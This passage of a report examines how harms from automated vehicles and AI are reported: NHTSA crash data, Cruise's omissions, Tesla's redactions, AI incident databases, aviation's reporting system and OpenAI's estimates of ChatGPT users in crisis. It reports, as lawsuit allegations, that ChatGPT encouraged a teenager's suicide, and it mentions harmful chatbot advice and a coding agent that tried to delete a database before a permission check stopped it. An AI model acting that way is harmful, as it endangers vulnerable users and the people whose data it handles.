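|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems; no report for Level 2 unless another row applies |
| Lesser damage, automated driving systems only | Following month | Following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

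NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays to meet it, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for three years, received 14, and kept the order "in its current form". In June 2026 it withdrew an earlier proposal for a voluntary scheme for sharing safety information about automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

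The $1,000 threshold makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. If a human driver gently bumps the back of a waiting robotaxi, the company may no longer have to report it. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, so the threshold could reduce reported crashes by a fair number even if the cars are no safer.

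A company must report the crashes it learns of, even from a newspaper or a lawsuit, but it does not have to look for them. This matters most for Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may report more crashes because it knows about more. A carmaker whose vehicles don't may have to wait for the owner to call, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 90 while the other learned of 20, the first would look more than four times as dangerous. A carmaker can therefore keep its count low by collecting less data, much as a developer can avoid bad test results by not testing.

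Tesla's cars send back a lot of data. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed about 85% of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. He thinks Tesla drivers use these systems for more miles than other carmakers' customers, which would also raise the count. But automatic reporting can miss the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a June 2026 letter that Tesla receives no data if the impact destroys the car's transmitter.

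The label on a system also affects what its maker has to report. The federal order covers serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but not minor scrapes, which might need a report if they involved a driverless Waymo. PrimeVitas AI, a company in Kansas, told NHTSA that Tesla's paid ride service in California runs on a Level 2 system and so has no safety reporting duties. If the Level 2 label is right, Tesla still has to report serious crashes during those rides, but not minor scrapes.

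### Fourteen crashes against 1,352

NHTSA does not collect mileage from companies, so its crash counts alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Comparing counts without mileage can be misleading. For example, by February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin since starting its service there in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). The California State Assembly gives a total of 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California since 2021 across all companies.

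If every one of those California crashes had involved a Waymo car, which is an unfair assumption, Waymo would have had about 97 times as many crashes as Tesla. Tesla's financial results showed roughly 700,000 paid robotaxi miles through November 2025, which suggests about 800,000 by mid-January.

| | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis in Austin, June 2025 to January 2026 | 14 | about 800,000 | 17.5 |
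| All California crashes since 2021, divided by Waymo's miles from 2023 to September 2025 | 1,352 | 61.5 million | 22 |

The ratio falls from 97 to about 1.3. This still overstates Waymo's crash rate, because the crashes listed for Waymo include other companies' crashes and cover a longer period than the miles do. A proper count could put Waymo's rate well below Tesla's.

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies either. With only 14 crashes, the data are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million miles. Tesla's cars usually carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented some crashes. The cities differ, and the reporting threshold changed partway through the California period. Rates based on all crashes also mostly measure minor ones. California, Arizona and Texas alone account for 2,024 crashes since 2021, but companies reported only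 218 injury crashes nationwide in that time, seven of them serious.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video from the car. The DMV said in its suspension order of 24 October that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full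 video to regulators but had internet problems. The staff had also decided to rely on the video alone, so they did not mention the dragging aloud, although at least 100 employees already knew about it.

A bad connection is a weaker explanation for the omission from the written reports. At the time, NHTSA's order required a report within a day and an update within ten days. Cruise filed both but left the dragging out of each, according to the consent order it later signed with NHTSA. The company had already noticed and recorded the dragging, which was the most important fact about the crash.

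The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, and Cruise never got them back. (The Assembly's paper sometimes calls this suspension a revocation.) The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to submit a plan for better reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits and regulators' trust cost far more, since General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

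Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. Weeks before the crash, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV negotiated a voluntary agreement with Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can order a company to reduce its fleet, hours or service area. Because these penalties are milder, the DMV may use them more often, which would make them a more credible threat to a company deciding what to report.

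### Waymo publishes and Tesla redacts

Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars have driven without a human driver, along with a list of crashes that readers can match to its NHTSA reports. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated that over 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. By September 2025, the comparison on Waymo's website covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer such crashes.

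Independent researchers can check the crash list against NHTSA's data, read Waymo's descriptions of the crashes and recalculate the number of crashes per mile. They cannot check the mileage against the cars' logs or the descriptions against the video. They also have to estimate how many crashes human drivers never report to the police, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better by comparison. Serious crashes are rare enough that estimates of how often they happen remain uncertain.

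Waymo presents this openness as a way to earn public trust. It also needs regulators' permission to expand, and its figures help its case. It is less open about how its cars work. In 2022 it sued the DMV to stop the release of parts of its permit application, including details of how it handles emergencies and analyses crashes, arguing that these were trade secrets. A court granted a preliminary injunction.

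NHTSA's order lets a company request confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the version of the driving system, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to operate, and the written narrative. Tesla has requested it for all three on nearly all its Level 2 reports. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of the narratives, whereas General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none. In 2025, Tesla opposed a *Washington Post* lawsuit over the redacted data, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its system performed. That argument is reasonable for version numbers but weaker for whole narratives, since NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the words that need protection.

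Tesla also redacted the narratives of its robotaxi crashes for almost a year. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported in May 2026 that Tesla had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative, and that it had then quietly released all 17. Most of the crashes were not the system's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in which remote operators took control of cars that needed help and drove one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. By July, Tesla had filed 22 robotaxi reports, and Electrek (2026) identified a third crash with a remote operator, in Houston. Tesla seems to have kept releasing narratives, at least for robotaxis. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes the narrative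 of a September 2026 crash in which a car in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

Tesla has not extended this openness to its Level 2 systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the explanations. Outsiders can recover a little of the missing information. Lambert uses the city, vehicle, time and speed in a redacted report to look for a matching crash in the local press. This can connect a report to a known death, but it can't show why the car stopped, which software version it was running, or how many similar cars completed the same journey safely.

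### Does the safer company disclose more?

Waymo's publications fit the theory of unraveling, in which sellers with good results disclose them and buyers distrust sellers who don't. But comparing Waymo with Tesla is a poor test of the theory because it is partly circular. People believe that Waymo is safe largely because of figures Waymo published, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to calculate a comparable rate for Tesla. The other carmakers don't provide a clear test either. General Motors and Toyota may publish their crash narratives because their systems are safe, or because they have few crashes to describe and little data about each one.

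Comparing Tesla's two products is more informative, since the company's lawyers and general attitude to secrecy are presumably the same for both. Tesla now publishes narratives for a small number of robotaxi crashes, most of them mild, but withholds them for thousands of Level 2 crashes, some of them fatal. This is how a company would behave if it disclosed good news and hid bad news, or if it feared lawsuits. Tesla has reason to fear them, since a Florida jury ordered it in August 2025 to pay about $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash.

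Tesla spent nearly a year hiding robotaxi narratives that were mostly harmless to it, which is harder for the theory to explain. The expense of reporting can't be the reason. Going by NHTSA's estimates of staff time and wages, a report costs a company about $250, and Tesla had to write the narratives anyway. Redacting them took extra work, because each redaction request needs a supporting letter, a certificate and two versions of the report. Perhaps Tesla applied one policy to everything without weighing each case. It may also have expected little punishment for silence, and customers did keep booking rides. In the model by Jung and Kwon, outside news can push a company to release results that are better than people fear. Tesla released the narratives three months after widespread coverage of its crash count, which fits the model, but the company's reasons can only be guessed.

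The evidence on penalties is also limited. A company that fails to report fully can now be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. Cruise left out the dragging despite large potential fines, and it eventually paid NHTSA about 1% of today's maximum. The omission came to light because several agencies were looking at the same crash and talked to one another. Other companies may have reported more carefully afterwards, but the rules changed too soon for a clean comparison of the years before and after. Reporting problems continued, and in August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

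Even with a strict penalty for omission, the public learns nothing if the company tells the regulator everything and marks it confidential. Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about its new robotaxi, the Cybercab, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of those answers contains no information.

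## Incident databases built from news reports

Most AI systems have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a scammer clones someone's voice, the public usually finds out from a journalist. Two of the largest public records of AI harm, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mainly on news stories. Their contents therefore depend on what reporters cover and how the people running the databases select and sort the stories.

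### Who fills the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from the non-profit Partnership on AI, and it opened to the public in November 2020. He wanted engineers, product managers and risk officers to look up how earlier systems had failed so they wouldn't repeat the mistakes. He modeled it on aviation, and the database partly attributes that industry's 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to its habit of examining its own failures.

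Anyone can submit a news story or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether to accept it. The database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, followed by anonymous contributors with 156. Atherton (2026) reports that incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, so he has submitted more than half of the total.

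The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. They included a cluster from Kosovo and many older events, because Atherton had been working through past news coverage. A chart of incidents by the date they entered the database would therefore partly reflect which coverage he had been reading.

The work also needs steady funding. The AI Incident Database announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance firms, which get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. These firms have a commercial reason to support a public record of AI failures, since it helps them show customers the need for compliance services. For the same reason, they might prefer a long list of incidents.

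### What counts as one incident

Editors of the AI Incident Database treat each source as a report and each event as an incident, so thirty articles about one crash make one incident. A later lawsuit or recall normally adds a report to the same incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company's AI project leaks employees' data because of an ordinary fault in access controls, the leak doesn't qualify as an incident.

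The guide also normally excludes failures that stay inside a test, service outages that cause only inconvenience, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. Some of these go into a separate collection of "issues", which are harms that could happen but haven't yet.

The rule on near misses is fairly narrow. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, the event qualifies because someone outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Editors would probably also leave out a case in which a permission check stopped a coding agent from deleting a database.

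*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviews more than 750 incidents to find the kinds that were hardest to record. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. The database lists it as one incident, although each family's experience could count separately, and nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. When a chatbot with millions of users makes the same mistake thousands of times, editors also have to decide how many of those cases deserve an entry.

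Some harms have no obvious victim. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result, which may damage society even if no individual viewer can point to an injury. Paeth and colleagues also found that reports about several crashes of the same car model often lack the technical details needed to tell the causes apart.

These choices make a raw count of incidents hard to interpret. The Dutch scandal, which brought down a government, counts as one incident, and so does a court filing with invented citations.

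### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD uses software for most of the work that Atherton does by hand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI.
2. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, or unrelated.
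3. The models then label each article separately. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its first label was.
4. Another model writes a summary from three articles and checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

The OECD monitor lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from the method. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A fatal crash could therefore produce a second entry when police arrest someone and a third when the trial begins. Human editors would try to keep all three under one incident.

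The monitor's rate of growth is uncertain. The OECD's description gives both "around 10" and an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the 2025 average at about 330 a month, which is close to the lower figure. The OECD does not independently check the facts in the news stories.

### When the news changes subject

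In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) used reports in the AI Incident Database on events since 1996 to study how coverage of AI incidents had changed. The three business students converted each report's text into numbers, used software to group similar reports, and plotted the groups on a map. They published the results on the database's blog without peer review.

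From 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars formed some of the clearest groups. Coverage then moved towards systems that affect many people, such as predictive policing, and, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, towards generative AI. Stories about robots became much less common, which could equally mean that robots caused less harm or that journalists turned to newer topics.

Chen and colleagues also found a dip in 2022, which they attribute to a problem with data collection. A low count for 2022 would exaggerate any growth measured from that year, such as the eightfold rise in incidents involving malicious use of AI that TIME reported. Scams and deepfakes have very probably increased even so.

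The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's stories into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracked each theme's share of coverage and found that some shares rose, some fell, and some came and went.

A category's share of incidents can fall even as the number of incidents in it rises. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 incidents one year and 150 of 2,000 the next, its share falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the number of privacy incidents rises by half. A regulator would be wrong to move staff away from privacy because of the smaller share.

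The OECD's website reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while a presentation by the OECD team describes the share as stable. Neither trend shows whether AI has become safer per use, because more news about product launches would lower the share even if AI systems caused just as much harm.

### Who responds after harm

News stories rarely explain why a system failed, so the database's editors hoped that companies would fill in the details. In 2023 they began marking reports that contained an official response from whoever had built or used the system. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports and classified them by who had built the system, who had used it and who had suffered harm. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one marked report.

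Only 5 of the 163 marked responses were official public statements from those responsible. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. None of the five gave enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. The other 158 were mostly remarks companies made to journalists, often blaming someone else, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

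Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who was responsible doesn't make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses.

These percentages are weaker evidence about companies than they look. An anonymous person who makes a deepfake is unlikely to publish an official statement, so the responses in those cases came from other people. For example, after fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated among students, the database recorded 21 responses, which included parents organising, police investigating and politicians proposing new laws. The percentages therefore mostly show which incidents made the public angry enough to act. They also rest on small numbers, since 29% of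 48 is only 14 incidents.

The study tentatively suggests that companies respond better to organisations harmed by their AI systems than to ordinary users. Microsoft responded to Tay with a blog post, but it opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. The difference is plausible because an organisation can usually make more trouble for Microsoft than a single user can, but two cases are too few to establish it.

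### What is missing, and how the editors answer

News reports are a poor source of near misses. In an early set of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database that researchers classified, 15 were near misses, 41 caused harm and 44 were unclear. Even if every unclear case had been a near miss, near misses would make up 59% of the set, well below the 82% of reported incidents that caused no harm in the hospital study cited by Wei and Heim.

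Technical causes are usually missing too. One exception is the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Richards and colleagues describe how the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in that case, ranging from the technology to the company's culture. He could do so because government investigators had published detailed reports, but few other AI incidents get an official investigation.

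The victims in the news are also unrepresentative. A deepfake of a film star attracts reporters, whereas someone rejected by hiring software may never learn that software made the decision. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent incidents from wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language news. They think it misses harm inside private organisations and harm from routine administration.

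The editors accept much of the criticism. Their guide describes the database as a selective public record and warns researchers not to use its counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts would be missing even if the law required companies to report. Logs can be incomplete or destroyed, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. They point out that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

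That is a good argument for keeping records despite the gaps, but some gaps are easier to fill than others. For example, investigators could probably explain what caused EchoLeak if they could see the company's logs.

The database is still useful for learning what kinds of harm AI can cause. A developer planning a health chatbot can read about the helpline bot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Richards and colleagues cite a study of a university course in which using the database made AI harms seem more urgent to students. The database also helps researchers study how institutions behave after something goes wrong, as the New Jersey case shows.

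Other organisations also use the data. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's incidents by risk and severity. The project's results have appeared in TIME and the *World Disasters Report*. Better classification can make the incidents easier to compare, but the database still lacks incidents that no journalist covered.

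### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation crashes, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects aviation workers' accounts of mistakes and hazards, mostly from events that ended safely. American aviation therefore does not depend on journalists to find its failures.

The system grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

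The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of it, since the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the FAA continued to pay for the system.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of an incident. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the person for more detail. They remove names and other identifying details, and return a stamped slip that proves when the person reported. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

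The slip is valuable because the FAA has agreed to waive the fine or suspension if it learns of a violation some other way and the person reported it within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have had another in the previous five years. The agreement does not cover crimes or accidents.

| Feature | How it changes the incentive to report | Nearest equivalent for AI |
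|---|---|---|
| NASA receives the reports | A report doesn't go to the agency that can punish the reporter | A confidential site run by MITRE, a non-profit, mainly for attacks on AI systems |
| Analysts remove names | Employers and colleagues are less likely to identify the reporter | Anonymous submissions to the AI Incident Database, which need a public source |
| Prompt reporters can avoid a penalty | Staying silent becomes riskier than reporting | Almost none |

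NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year by the late 2010s, compared with the 148 incidents the AI Incident Database added in three months of 2026. But NASA's counts can't measure how often mistakes happen either. The number of reports has grown enormously since the 1970s, while flying has become much safer. People choose whether to report, and airline pilots send most of the reports. The offer of protection probably attracts more reports of rule violations, especially ones the FAA may already have noticed, than of hazards nobody could be punished for. Each report gives one person's view of events, which NASA generally can't verify.

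It is also hard to say how much of that safety came from reporting. Better engines, cockpit warning systems and training all helped.

### What a similar system for AI would need

No profession witnesses AI failures the way pilots witness failures in flight. Nearly every airline flight has at least two trained people in the cockpit who can tell when something has gone wrong. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the only witness may be a user who believes it. The developer's engineers might notice a pattern in the logs, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements and usually have no outside body to report it to.

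A neutral recipient would be easier to create. The Anti-Corruption Report article says that the MITRE site, launched in April 2025, encourages companies to report malicious acts such as tampering with models and voice cloning. In most of these cases the company is the victim, so it has less to be ashamed of. A company whose own model caused the harm would need much stronger assurances before reporting it. California's frontier AI law has created a confidential way to report some incidents, but the reports go to the state.

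Relief from a penalty is the hardest feature to copy. A pilot who reports a mistake may save her licence, but most AI engineers have no licence to lose. An engineer may risk her job by reporting a failure to an outside body, and she usually risks nothing by staying silent. Lawyers do hold licences, and courts have punished some of them for filing documents with citations that AI invented. A bar association could offer leniency to lawyers who promptly report such errors and the tool that produced them.

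Lawmakers would have to create a penalty for companies before they could offer relief from it. They would also need to limit the relief, or a developer could release a carelessly made product and escape punishment by reporting the harm quickly. NHTSA's crash order instead threatens companies with fines if they don't report. Threatening fines works better when someone else is likely to discover the event, as happened with Cruise.

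No single kind of reporting would cover all of these cases, so in a 2024 report for CSET, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, who now sits on the AI Incident Database's board, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. They found that voluntary reporting in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They recommended a standard way to classify AI incidents and an independent agency to investigate the significant ones, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes.

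Suppose a hospital's AI tool fails to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under a combined system, the law could require the tool's maker to report any deaths it learned of. A nurse who caught an error in time could report it voluntarily, and a patient's family could report harm that both the hospital and the maker had missed. Investigators could then compare the three accounts with the tool's logs. The nurse would still need protection from her employer, and the investigators would need the legal power to obtain the logs.

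The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly to its monitor, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would add some harms that never made the news. But court rulings often take years and near misses seldom lead to lawsuits, so the monitor would still depend on voluntary reports.

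## ChatGPT's figures on users in crisis

When a chatbot harms someone, the evidence is usually in a private conversation. Journalists can report on a single user's death, but only the company that runs the chatbot can search millions of conversations for other people in danger. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from such a search. They covered ChatGPT users who seemed to be planning suicide, showed signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an extreme, often reckless state of high energy), or seemed too attached to the chatbot.

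### Nine weeks from a lawsuit to an estimate

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. According to Tech Justice Law (2025), a group that represents the family, he first used ChatGPT for homework. The suit alleges that the chatbot later encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in a blog post the same day that GPT-5, released earlier that month, had made significant progress on avoiding emotional reliance. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days.

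In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor" their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, using a power meant for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The companies must answer the FTC but need not publish their answers. A company that had never measured these effects would have to tell the regulator so.

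California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October. Two weeks later OpenAI published its estimates.

The lawsuit probably didn't prompt OpenAI to begin the measurement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the estimates, notes that the original GPT-5 system card had already mentioned work on better benchmarks for emotional distress. That card predates the suit. The Raines, the FTC or the California legislature may still have led OpenAI to speed up the work or publish the results, but the events are too close together to separate their effects.

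### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) outlines the method. Staff wrote detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and how ChatGPT should respond to them. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. An automated system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit, and OpenAI estimated how common they were.

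The post gives percentages but no user count. The numbers of people below come from applying those percentages to the more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Altman had reported earlier that month.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
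| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially. One reason is that when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in crisis and the system finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it flags about 1,800 people in total, or 0.18%, more than half of whom are not in crisis. If it wrongly flags only one in 2,000, the total falls to about 1,300, or 0.13%. The published rate would drop by more than a quarter even though the number of people in crisis hadn't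 changed. In the post, OpenAI explains this problem in a footnote but doesn't give the system's error rates or say whether the estimates allow for them.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote model answers, advised on the approach and rated ChatGPT's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each call half of the replies bad at random will agree 50% of the time, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. The post doesn't describe any clinician checking whether the users the system flagged were really in crisis, so the clinical reviews support OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT's behaviour better than they support the table above.

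### The rate of bad answers

Most of the post is about how ChatGPT's replies have improved. OpenAI estimates that an update in early October cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, by 65% in other challenging mental health conversations, and by about 80% in conversations involving emotional reliance.

OpenAI didn't publish the rates of bad replies before and after the 65% cut. If 5% of the 1.2 million users with suicidal conversations had been getting a bad reply each week, the cut would reduce their number from 60,000 to 21,000. If the starting rate was 0.5%, it would fall from 6,000 to 2,100. OpenAI must have had estimates of both rates to calculate the reduction, so it chose to publish the reduction without them, as Google did with Gemini 1.5's refusals.

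The post gives absolute scores for a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them and the previous one in 77%. But OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so multiplying the new model's 9% error rate by 1.2 million wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT failed.

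### Did ChatGPT cause the distress?

The estimates can't show whether ChatGPT makes users more or less likely to become suicidal. If 1,000 users talk to ChatGPT about suicide in a given week, the count is 1,000 whether all of them were suicidal before they opened the app, 200 of them became suicidal because of earlier conversations with it, or another 100 would have been suicidal if ChatGPT hadn't persuaded them to see a doctor.

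OpenAI leans towards the first explanation. It writes that emotional distress exists in all human societies, so a growing user base will include some people who are suffering. This surely explains many of the cases, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT made some users worse.

Comparing ChatGPT's rate with the rate of suicidal thoughts in the general population would also be inconclusive, because surveys ask people directly and usually cover a year, while OpenAI counted only what people typed in a week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. Many suicidal people never tell a chatbot, and the system may wrongly count novelists and worried friends who mention suicide.

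Emotional attachment is a partial exception, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But it is unclear how many attached users are worse off, or how many would otherwise have relied just as heavily on a game or an online forum.

OpenAI could test whether an update reduces signs of distress by releasing it to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with people still using the old version. Outside researchers can't run that experiment without the company's help. The post gives no breakdown by age, although the Raine case and the FTC's orders were both about young people.

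### What the lawsuits brought out

The most specific claims about OpenAI's internal monitoring come from people suing it. The Raines' complaint, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, with more than 50% confidence in 181 of those flags and more than 90% in 23. If this is right, OpenAI had noticed and recorded the danger while Adam was alive. The choice of threshold also matters a great deal, since staff assigned to read every message that scored over 90% would have received 23 messages, while a 50% threshold would have sent them 181.

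The complaint also alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because ChatGPT's count may well include replies offering crisis resources, which Fortune reports that ChatGPT sometimes provided.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied causing Adam's death and said he had broken its terms of service. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted selectively from his conversations. It gave the court fuller logs under seal, so the public can't read them.

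Courts can also order a company to hand over records. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge gave the company about a week to send the man's chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs went only to her legal team and may never become public.

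Lawsuits are also slow. Plaintiffs filed seven more in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the California cases, including the Raines', and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but decided only that it could run alongside a related state case. By late October there was no public sign of a settlement or trial date in the Raine case, or of a ruling on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

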